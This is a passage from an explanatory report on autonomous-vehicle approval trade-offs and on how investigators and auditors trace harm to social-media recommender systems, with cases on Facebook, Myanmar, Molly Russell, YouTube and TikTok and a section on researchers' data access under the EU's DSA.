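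But a regulator does not know in advance whether a new fleet will be this good. Suppose another company's cars have three times as many serious crashes as human drivers, or 84 more over the same distance (126 instead of 42). A year-long approval process that never makes a mistake prevents those 84 crashes if the fleet is bad. If the fleet is as good as Waymo's, the delay leads to 40 serious crashes that the fleet would have avoided. The process therefore reduces serious crashes on average if the chance of a bad fleet is above 40 ÷ (40 + 84), or 32%.

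Two assumptions change that result a great deal.

- If the regulator could detect a bad fleet and stop it within three months, approval would prevent only 21 crashes. The chance of a bad fleet would have to be above 66% to justify the delay.
- If a good fleet were only 20% safer than human drivers, a year's delay would cost about 8 crashes instead of 40. With the bad fleet running for a full year, approval would be worthwhile above a chance of about 9%.

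Checking vehicles after they enter service is therefore easiest to defend when the regulator can act fast, and NHTSA's record on this is mixed. Its inquiry into school buses began in October 2025, and 13 months later it was still examining whether the recall had worked. But prior approval might not have found the fault either, because Waymo introduced it in a routine software release while the fleet was in service, and an authority that approves a vehicle once without reviewing its updates would miss such faults.

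Starting with a small fleet limits the number of crashes if the vehicles turn out to be unsafe, and sacrifices little if they turn out to be safe. At the same crash rate, a fleet that drives 2 million miles in its first year will cause a hundredth as many crashes as one that drives 200 million. California's permits, Zoox's exemption and China's trials all let a regulator allow a service to expand as evidence accumulates. But the evidence has to be relevant to the next expansion. For example, a company that wants to go from a hundred cars to a thousand should first have to show that its remote assistants and hotline can cope with a power cut.

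## Tracing harm back to a recommender system

After the Uber crash in Tempe, investigators traced the failure from the sensors to the brakes on a timeline measured in tenths of a second. Harm linked to a recommender system may build up over months, and usually only the platform has a full record of what it showed each user. An investigator has to work back from the harm to the software, and each step needs its own evidence.

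### The chain of evidence

| What the investigator must establish | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A harm occurred | For one person, medical records or an inquest. For a group, a higher rate of harm than among similar people without the exposure |
| The person or group saw certain content | A log of what appeared on screen and for how long. Likes and shares are a partial substitute |
| The recommender supplied it | The source of each view, such as a search, a followed account, a friend's message or autoplay |
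| The ranking objective explains why | The weights in use on that date, and the reactions the system predicted for each post |
| A different ranking would have shown less of it | An A/B test, or a rerun of the same candidate posts with different weights |

An investigator who is 80% sure of each of the five links, given that the earlier ones hold, can be only about 33% sure (0.8⁵) that all five hold.

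A friend and the recommender can both be responsible for a user seeing a post. If a friend reshares a false story and the ranking moves it from 200th place to the top of the feed, the user probably sees it only because both things happened. An investigator needs to know who shared the post and where it would have appeared without the ranking.

Tracing harm to a recommender system also requires showing that the content contributed to the harm. A teenager who is already ill may see posts about self-harm without getting worse because of them. To look for harm to a group, researchers can compare places with different exposure to the content. Amnesty International (2022) cites a study of the Rwandan genocide which found that killings were 65–77% higher in villages that received a propaganda radio station's signal than in those that did not.

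### How a ranking objective can lead to harm

Engagement usually tracks what people value, so ranking by predicted reactions works tolerably well for most posts. It works worst at the top of the feed, because the few posts that score highest out of thousands are the ones expected to draw the most reactions, and some of them do so by being provocative rather than good. In a December 2019 Facebook memo quoted by Amnesty International, an employee warned that a comment saying you hate a post could count as a reason to show it more widely. People who want an audience also notice which posts get attention and write more like them.

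The system also learns from behaviour that its own ranking has influenced. In an invented example, 2% of the posts a teenager sees are about depression, and she reacts to 30% of those and 10% of other posts. At each update, the system shows each subject in proportion to the reactions it drew last time. The ratio of depression posts to other posts therefore triples with every update, and depression posts rise from 2% of her feed to 6%, 16%, 36%, 62% and, after five updates, 83%.

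Her interests have not changed during those five updates, and she is still three times as likely to react to a post about depression. But her history now consists mostly of reactions to such posts, which could lead a new model trained on it to overestimate her interest. Real systems limit this process somewhat, for example by lowering the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

How quickly a feed changes depends on how often the system updates. With weekly updates, a parent or friend might notice that something was wrong before the feed had changed much, but with hourly updates it could change completely in an afternoon. A vulnerable user is especially exposed because an illness can make some posts harder to scroll past, and a pause caused by distress may look the same in the data as one caused by enjoyment.

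### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would prioritize interactions between friends and family. He argued that such interactions were better for people's well-being than passively watching videos, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company also had a commercial reason for the change, because users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, as Metz reported for CNN Business.

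*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe Facebook's new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Facebook gave each reaction a number of points, then adjusted them for how well the people involved knew each other.

| Reaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
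| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people attacked BuzzFeed or argued about race. At 30 points each, 16,000 comments would be worth as much as 480,000 likes.

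Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's own researchers reached similar conclusions, finding that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. A Polish party's social media team told the researchers that the change had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from half to 80%, and Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own tactics, but Facebook heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

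The change had benefits too. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful, and those posts were more trustworthy. The decline in comments slowed. But in surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had fallen.

Facebook's weighting of the angry-face emoji became the best-known part of the story after Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported it in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Facebook began counting an angry reaction as five likes in 2017 and cut this to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

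The angry emoji's role is easy to overstate. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that Facebook gave the same extra weight to all five new reactions, including "love". Angry was the least used, with 429 million clicks a week, compared with 11 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. Even at five points each, angry clicks would have made up less than 2% of the points from angry, love and like combined. They had influence because they were concentrated on harmful posts. A comment, worth up to 30 points, could raise the ranking of a post that started an argument far more than an angry click could.

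Facebook's staff proposed several changes to the ranking.

| Proposal | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Remove the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares | Made the change for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if that reduced engagement |
| Give less weight to emoji reactions common on toxic posts | Rejected a worldwide change in 2019. In 2020 it cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, then angry to zero that September |
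| Demote posts with an unusually high share of angry reactions | Introduced a mechanism in April 2019, with unknown effects |
| Rely less on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Announced wider tests in August 2021 |

An existing safeguard was also failing. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software classified as harmful, which was usually enough to push it well down the feed. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that some posts scored as high as a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top.

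The results of these changes are the best evidence in this case because they show what happened under a different ranking. After Facebook set the weight of angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, graphic violence and disturbing content, and were just as active. Facebook raised the weights of "love" and "sad" at about the same time and stopped counting one-character comments, so the change to angry reactions may not explain all of the improvement. In early tests, the change to reshares also reduced the spread of false content.

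Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that some of these had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* also quotes the company as saying that it made the change to improve people's experience.

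Stone's reply answers a stronger claim than the documents support, since a ranking can make divisions worse without being their source. But it does identify the weakest part of the case, which is the evidence of harm. The leaked research is good evidence that Facebook's ranking favoured certain posts because of its objective, and that different weights would have shown fewer of them. It is much weaker evidence of harm because the researchers measured what was in people's feeds and recorded what political parties told them, but did not measure how much more hostile any country became as a result. The documents that Gizmodo published are also fragmentary, and an employee's opinion in a memo deserves less weight than an experiment.

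### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A year later, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar concluded that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior military officials for genocide. Hateful posts about the Rohingya were common on Facebook, which for most users in Myanmar was the internet. The harm is well established, but the role of Facebook's ranking is harder to establish, and the three main assessments treat it very differently.

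The UN mission described Facebook as "a useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate, and the company's response as "slow and ineffective". According to Amnesty International, the mission itself reported a post targeting a human rights defender four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. The post came down several weeks later, after the mission used a personal contact at the company.

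The mission did not attribute any of the violence to ranking. It said the effect of Facebook posts on real-world violence still needed a thorough independent examination, and regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar. One of its three members, Chris Sidoti, later told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. The lack of a finding against ranking is therefore not evidence that ranking was harmless.

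Facebook commissioned and paid for the second assessment, BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), though BSR, a non-profit consultancy, kept editorial control. Under the UN framework BSR used, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or only be linked to it through its products. A company that contributes to a harm has to stop doing so, while one that is only linked to it has more discretion over how to respond. BSR judged that Facebook was directly linked to the risks of hate speech and incitement but did not cause or contribute to them, because they came from users who broke Facebook's rules.

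That judgement makes sense if Facebook only hosted the posts and was slow to remove them, but it is hard to defend if Facebook's software promoted them to more people. BSR concentrated on moderation, although it also recommended research into how hate speech spread. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticised BSR's assessment for avoiding difficult questions that the UN mission had raised.

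Facebook accepted in its response, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. Most of the remedies concerned moderation, such as hiring 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. But Facebook evidently thought that distribution also affected the risk, because it began to limit the distribution of violent and dehumanising content while reviewers checked it, and planned to do the same for posts from sensational pages.

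Amnesty International's *Myanmar*, the summary of its 2022 report, goes furthest, concluding that Meta, as Facebook's owner is now called, "substantially contributed" to the harm. It blames both moderation and ranking, but argues that better moderation would not have been enough. In a 2019 document, a Facebook employee cited an estimate that the company acted on only about 2% of the hate speech on its platform. Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2020 that Facebook itself found about 94% of the hate speech it took down. Both figures could be right, since out of 1,000 hateful posts, Facebook might remove 20 and find 19 of those without a user's report. The other 980 could still be distributed through ranking.

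Amnesty International's best evidence on ranking is an internal Facebook investigation from 2020 into a video by U Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya monk whom Facebook had banned in 2018. More than 70% of the video's views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends, so these viewers had mostly not searched for it. However, according to the same document, chaining accounted for 53% of all the time people in Myanmar spent watching videos on Facebook. Views and viewing time are different measures, but the comparison suggests that the monk's video depended on autoplay only somewhat more than an ordinary video. The investigation also took place three years after the violence.

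Some earlier evidence comes from Myanmar. In 2014 activists persuaded Facebook to offer stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful content. Matt Schissler, an academic then working there, said the algorithms counted the stickers as engagement and so made the posts more popular. From 2016 Facebook also paid publishers in the country according to the clicks and views their articles drew. In 2015 legitimate news organisations ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there, but by 2018 clickbait and fake news sites had replaced all six.

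The 2018 ranking change cannot explain violence that began in August 2017, although Facebook had already increased the weight of emoji reactions in 2017. Some hateful content also reached people without being recommended. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines the military's role in spreading such content through material on 43 Facebook pages. People who choose to follow a page can see its posts without a recommendation. The military and nationalist groups also paid Facebook to promote their posts.

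In Myanmar, the harm is certain and many people saw hateful content, but only part of the evidence that the recommender supplied it comes from the relevant period. Nobody has shown how much less hate people would have seen in 2017 under a different ranking. Particular posts are also difficult to connect to the acts of soldiers under military command. Victoire Rio, who worked on digital rights in Myanmar, argues that years of campaigns on Facebook helped create public support for the crackdown. That is plausible, and Facebook's ranking probably gave those campaigns a larger audience, but the evidence does not allow an estimate of how much violence a different ranking would have prevented.

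### The death of Molly Russell

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died by self-harm, naming both her depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". He set out his reasons in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, addressed to the government and the platforms, where he found it likely that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

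This finding goes beyond the evidence on Facebook's ranking change or Myanmar because it connects specific content to one person's death. Walker noted that some of the posts romanticised self-harm, while others discouraged contact with people who might have helped. But "more than minimal" is a low threshold, and he also recognised her depressive illness as a cause. An inquest does not decide whether a company is legally liable, unlike the trials that reached verdicts on recommender design in 2026.

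According to the Good Law Project, Molly had saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which 2,100, or 13%, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. She therefore saw a great deal of such material, but the figures leave out posts she looked at without reacting, so they do not show how much of her feed it made up. The share would have been 13% if she reacted to all posts equally often, but about 5% if she was three times as likely to react to these posts as to others, as in the invented example.

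The counts also do not show how each post reached her. Walker found separately that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which they selected and provided without her asking. He did not say this of all the material, so she may have searched for some of it or received it from accounts she followed.

Walker's report therefore supports the first three links in the chain, though the third only for part of the content, and does not cover the other two in any detail. Walker listed the use of algorithms among his concerns, along with the lack of age checks and parental controls, but he did not give the weights behind the recommendations or estimate what she would have seen under a different ranking. After the coroner gave his conclusion, Meta told The Independent that it was committed to making Instagram a positive experience for teenagers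 and would consider his full report carefully.

### Did users look for it themselves?

A platform can argue that a depressed teenager looks for posts about depression, and that a person who already hates a minority looks for posts that agree. Heavy exposure to such posts would then be a symptom of the problem, and the recommender would only be showing users what they would have searched for anyway. This argument should be taken seriously, because people in distress do search for others who feel the same way.

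But an existing interest doesn't rule out a large effect from the recommender. In the invented example, the teenager was more likely to react to posts about depression from the start, but the ranking also raised their share of her feed from 2% to 83%, so both contributed. It is more useful to ask how much of that content she would have seen without the ranking.

Investigators can use the platform's logs to help determine whether a user's exposure to self-harm posts began with the recommender or with the user's own searches. If the recommendations began before the user had searched for such posts or followed accounts that share them, the user's searches did not start the exposure. If the searches came first, the recommender might still have shown the user hundreds of posts in response to a few searches. Investigators would need the date and source of each view, including posts the user scrolled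 past.

Even a full log of sources can overstate the recommender's effect. In a 2016 presentation cited by Amnesty International, Facebook researchers attributed 64% of extremist group joins to the company's recommendation tools, but some of those people would have found the groups on their own. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a user sees 100 self-harm posts a week, 60 from recommendations and 40 from searches and followed accounts. If the platform stops recommending such posts and the user searches more, the total might fall to 55. The recommender would then have been responsible for 45 posts a week, the amount by which the total fell, even though it supplied 60.

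Facebook's experience with the angry reaction is some evidence against the idea that users were mainly getting what they wanted. After the change, they saw less misinformation and graphic violence but used Facebook as much as before. If most of them had been looking for such posts, they would probably have become less active. This average could still conceal a small group who strongly wanted these posts, which might include a vulnerable teenager.

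An interviewee quoted by Fortune (2022) said that people who had been close to Rohingya turned against them after nationalists spread hate on Facebook. If this was common, the posts reached well beyond people who were looking for them or already agreed with them. But an interviewee's memory of other people's opinions cannot show how much of the change was due to Facebook's ranking rather than the military's campaign or friends passing messages on.

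The clearest test is to give similar users different rankings and compare everything they see, including what they find by searching. A platform can do this ethically by reducing recommendations of harmful posts for a randomly chosen group, as it might when introducing a safety feature. Outside researchers more often use audit accounts on platforms such as YouTube and TikTok to record how quickly a feed changes when an account lingers on certain posts. Audit accounts can show that the system recommends harmful posts to users who haven't searched for them, but not what a depressed teenager would have looked for without those recommendations.

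## Measuring what a recommender shows people

Exposure is the content a recommender shows a user. Researchers outside a platform can measure it with accounts they run themselves, data real users donate, or records the platform must provide by law.

### Three sources of data

| | Audit accounts | Donated data | Platform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The feed of an account that behaves in a set way | What real people watched, and sometimes what they scrolled past | Whatever the platform logs and agrees or has to supply |
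| Control | A matching account that differs in one respect | Weighting, or a comparison of similar users | A comparison with independently collected data |
| Main cost | Phones or servers, and labelling | Recruiting and paying participants | Months of legal and security work |
| Typical error | The account does not behave like a person | Volunteers differ from other users | Missing records |

Researchers register an audit account with a chosen age and country, have it follow a script, and record every item that appears. They run a control account at the same time, because a feed also changes with the news. Much of the technical work goes into making the accounts look genuine. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers rented 100 residential internet addresses in the United States, matched each account's language and time zone to its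 address, and tested the set-up against several bot detectors before starting.

Users can donate data in two main ways. EU law entitles people to a copy of the data a platform holds about them, so a volunteer can download their viewing history, remove private details and pass on the rest. A volunteer can also install a browser extension that records what appears on each page, including recommendations they don't click. Downloaded histories usually leave out recommended videos that the user ignored, and browser extensions don't record what people watch in a phone app.

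Samples of volunteers also measure rare, heavy exposure poorly. Suppose, with invented figures, that harmful videos make up 50% of the feed for 1% of users and 0.5% for everyone else, so the average is about 1%. If the heavily exposed users are half as likely to donate their data, the estimate falls to about 0.75%. A sample of 1,000 would include only about five of them, too few to study separately.

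Platform records could avoid this problem because they cover every user, but researchers have lost much of their access. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that X withdrew its free research interface in 2023 and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later.

### An audit from design to result

Hilbert and colleagues (2023) ran an audit with 396 profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok. According to *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), which reanalysed the videos, the profiles represented an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old and a struggling 16-year-old, each in male, female, Black and White versions. There were 12 conditions, with an average of 33 profiles each. The ordinary 16-year-old is the control for the struggling one, since they differ only in mental health.

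A simpler audit, with invented figures, shows how researchers get from such a design to a rate.

1. They open 40 new accounts on a short-video app, all registered to 13-year-olds in the same country and started in the same hour.
2. Twenty "lingering" accounts watch every sad video to the end and skip the rest after three seconds. Twenty control accounts watch as many videos to the end, but choose them at random.
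3. Each account receives 500 videos, and the researchers save a copy of each one.
4. Two people label every video as harmful or harmless under written rules, without knowing which account received it. A third settles disagreements.
5. The researchers divide the number of harmful videos by the number of videos shown.

| Accounts | Videos shown | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingering | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |
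| Control | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Lingering therefore raised the rate by 11 percentage points. To allow for chance, the researchers should compare accounts rather than videos, because each video in a feed depends on what the account did before. If the rates of individual lingering accounts have a standard deviation of 8 points, and those of control accounts 1 point, the standard error of the difference is √(8²/20 + 1²/20), or 1.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about 7 to 15 points. Treating the 20,000 videos as independent would give a margin of only 0.7 points, which is far too narrow. With three accounts in each group, the margin would be about 20 points, and the researchers could not rule out that lingering had no effect.

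Step 3 matters because videos can disappear before they are downloaded. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* identified 4,492 short videos recommended in April and May 2023 but did not download them until October, when it could retrieve only 4,310. If the platforms had removed some of the missing 4% for breaking their rules, the sample would look slightly safer than the original feeds.

Labelling is the most expensive step, so researchers increasingly use software for it. Even a fairly accurate program can distort the result when harmful videos are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful videos but also flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag 15.2% of the videos shown to the lingering accounts and 5.9% of those shown to the controls, so a twelvefold difference would look less than threefold. Researchers who have measured the program's errors on a hand-labelled sample can correct for them:

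True rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the lingering accounts, this gives (15.2 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 12%.

Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, ran into this difficulty when they tested AI models as labellers. They collected more than 7,000 videos and simulated both passive and active users of different ages. Their preliminary results showed little difference between what youth and adult accounts saw. That is worrying for TikTok's age protections, although noisy labels can also make different feeds look alike.

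### Does YouTube lead viewers to extremism?

By 2019 journalists and campaigners were warning that YouTube's recommendations drew people step by step from mild political videos to extreme ones. Researchers have since tested this claim with each kind of outside evidence, and their findings depend heavily on which kind they used.

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, analysed 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They sorted the channels into mainstream media, the "Intellectual Dark Web" of commentators hostile to progressive politics, the more provocative "Alt-lite", and the white nationalist "Alt-right". They also examined more than 70 million comments and found that many people who commented on Alt-right videos had earlier commented on the milder channels. People could have made that move without YouTube's recommendations, so the researchers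 also collected over two million recommendations between May and July 2019. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web, but Alt-right videos could be reached only through recommended channels, not recommended videos.

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), a preprint by Haroon and colleagues, reports that two earlier audits found that 5% and 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. Both audits used accounts with no viewing history, so the recommendations were not personalised. The preprint argues that such figures are probably too low, because what real users watch affects their recommendations, which then affect what they watch next, and an account without a history never sets off this feedback.

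Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) analysed the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right viewers were a small and stable share of the news audience, and the researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused their viewing. According to the summary in *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), most reached far-right videos from a search, YouTube's home page or another website rather than through a chain of recommendations. But the home page is itself a list of personalised recommendations, so the finding is good evidence against the idea that recommendations led viewers from one video to the next, and much weaker evidence that the recommender had little influence.

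Chen and colleagues (2023) could see more of that influence because the 1,181 Americans in their 2020 study installed a browser extension that recorded both recommendations and visits. About 6% of participants watched a video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. These viewers had often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and most had expressed strong racial or gender resentment in an earlier survey. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for extremist videos. The study began too late to rule out that YouTube had helped form some viewers' opinions years earlier.

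Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 accounts to look like users with different political views, then recorded what YouTube recommended. The accounts received videos that matched their politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as they followed more recommendations. The researchers had described these recommendations as increasingly radical in their preprint, but in the published paper they reported no meaningful rise in extremity. They did find that a growing share of recommendations came from channels they classed as problematic, including conspiracy channels. That share never exceeded 2.5%, yet 36% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation. Both figures can be true because someone who sees 18 recommendations, each with a 2.5% chance of being problematic, has a 37% chance of seeing at least one.

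Hosseinmardi and colleagues then combined real viewing histories with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They used more than 150 Google accounts and cleared each account's history between experiments. Several bots first watched the same videos as one real person, each for half as long as that person had. One bot then continued with the person's actual choices, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always playing the next recommended video. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the bot that copied the person, and the difference was greatest for heavy partisans. When a partisan account switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

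This design comes closest to separating YouTube's influence from the viewer's, but a bot that follows a rule leaves out the viewer's choice among recommendations. Suppose YouTube offers ten videos at a time, each with a 10% chance of being extreme. A bot that picks at random will watch an extreme video 10% of the time. Given the same recommendations, a person who picks an extreme video whenever one appears will watch one 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Counting the available paths, recording a panel's clicks and running a rule-following bot would give three different results for the same system.

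The studies also cover different versions of YouTube, which said in 2019 that it had begun recommending fewer conspiracy and other "borderline" videos. Together, their results make it unlikely that YouTube often moved ordinary viewers to extremism between 2020 and 2022. The results are much less consistent about its effect on people already interested in extremist material, to whom it could keep recommending similar videos. Researchers can no longer repeat the trained-account experiments on the system that prompted the original warnings.

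### Teenage accounts on short-video feeds

Newer audits concentrate on TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels, where the app chooses the next video and the user mainly decides when to swipe. Watch time becomes a much more important signal, so how long an audit account watches each video can determine the audit's result.

Amnesty International's 2023 audit of TikTok, *Driven into Darkness*, used automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds interested in mental health. After five to six hours, almost half of the videos they received concerned mental health and were potentially harmful, about ten times the share for accounts without that interest. When researchers ran accounts by hand and rewatched such videos, more than half the feed was about mental health struggles within 3 to 20 minutes. The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that Molly Russell's family set up after her death, reported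 in 2025 that 97% of the Instagram Reels and 96% of the TikTok videos recommended to its accounts were harmful. Those accounts posed as a 15-year-old girl and had already engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression, so the percentages do not describe an average teenager's feed.

Platforms object that test accounts do not behave like real users. TikTok said this in 2022 about an audit by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The audit's accounts had paused on and liked every video they were shown about body image or mental health. The objection is a good reason not to treat an audit's percentage as an average for real users. But a platform that recommends self-harm videos to an account registered as a child has still failed to protect that account, even if its activity was unusually narrow.

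Academics have tried to answer the objection by basing their scripts on evidence. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) audited the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai after surveying 683 adolescents aged 12 to 17, more than half of whom said they gave videos likes. Some of its accounts, set to ages 13, 15 and 17, only received videos. Others first liked 10 to 20 ordinary videos, on subjects such as campus life, and followed 30 to 50 typical creators. Harmful videos in such a feed would be harder to dismiss as a result of the account's own activity. But the survey also found that many adolescents share videos with friends, which an isolated account cannot imitate.

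*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* instead gave an AI model a simulated user's opinions and each video's description and transcript, and had it predict whether the user would react. This is more flexible than a fixed script, but the researchers still have to define the opinions. Their instructions counted anything related to Donald Trump, Republicans or conservatives as one "support" stance, which would treat a conservative critic of Trump as a supporter.

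Donated data can show how many people behave like the audit accounts, which audits can't. If 3% of teenagers linger on sad videos as the accounts in the invented audit did, and the rest behave like the controls, the average rate of harmful videos is (0.03 × 12%) + (0.97 × 1%), or about 1.3%. A platform could truthfully call that low. But on a service with a million teenage users, that 3% would be 30,000 teenagers, and they would receive more than a quarter of all the harmful videos.

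In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's feed breaches the DSA by repeatedly showing users videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image after they interact with similar ones. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

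### What platforms must give researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from the largest platforms. Under Article 40(12), they apply to the platform itself for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, Article 40(4) also covers non-public data, including personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. Researchers could use those histories to see what appeared in real users' feeds without relying on volunteers or scripts.

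For non-public data, a national regulator has to vet the researchers first. Most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the decision usually falls to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its guidance, Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, sets out seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
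- show that they can keep the data secure
- request only the data and periods they need
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
- publish their results free of charge.

If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can then ask for changes, and the two sides may go to mediation before the researchers see any data, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

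In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi describe their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including TikTok's internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Coimisiún na Meán refused the request on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not adequately justified the data and periods it wanted, or shown that it could keep the data secure. Its members worked full time at Dutch universities, but it had not proved this affiliation because the documents were not in English or Irish.

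Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure, involving their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Strict checks make sense for data that could reveal what millions of people watched. But the difficulty extends well beyond one application. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), an account of a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reports that they had still approved none by mid-September, nearly 11 months after the portal opened. The route had therefore not yet produced any data on what recommenders show people.

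Researchers have had more success getting public data, though approval rates vary widely by platform. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) reports that X rejected about three-quarters of the applications that researchers reported to a Weizenbaum Institute tracker, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Approval does not guarantee usable data. Researchers who compared the platforms' data with posts they had collected themselves repeatedly found records missing. If a platform leaves out posts it has since deleted, a study based on its data will underestimate how much harmful content people saw at the time.

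The European Commission has pressed several platforms to improve researchers' access to data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta may have made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data, as DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025) reports. In July 2026 it accepted a plan that gives X six months to provide eligible researchers with free access and stop forbidding them to scrape public posts. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

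Regulators can sometimes get data that researchers cannot. In October 2026 TikTok, X and Meta lost a High Court challenge in London to data requests from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the companies must hand over extensive figures on how they moderate harmful content, including content that reaches children. These figures may show how much the platforms remove, but measuring exposure also requires knowing how often the remaining content appears in people's feeds.

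## Measuring what a recommender does to people

Researchers cannot tell from records of what people saw whether it changed their mood, opinions or health. They need to compare people with different feeds, ideally assigned at random. Platforms routinely run such comparisons, but mostly to find out what keeps people using the app.

### What a company's own tests can miss

Engineers usually begin with an offline test. They train a new ranking model on old records, leaving out the most recent week, and then check how well it predicts what users clicked, watched or shared in that week. One common score is the chance that the model ranks a post the user clicked above one the user ignored, so random guessing scores 50%.

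The score measures only how accurately a model predicts behavior. If a girl with an eating disorder watches every dieting video to the end, a model that predicts she will watch the next one scores better than a model that doesn't. An offline test also shares a weakness with a replay of a recorded drive, because nobody knows how users would have reacted to posts that the old system never showed them.

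The next step is an A/B test, in which the company gives the new ranking to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who keep the old one. This shows how people behave with the new ranking, but the tests often last only a few weeks, and companies judge them mainly by engagement, such as time spent and return visits. A harm that takes a year to develop will not appear in a four-week test. A company can keep a small group of users, called a holdout, on the old version for much longer, but a small group is little help in finding a rare harm.

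Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 100,000 users develop a serious illness each year, and that a new ranking raises this to 11. The number of users needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

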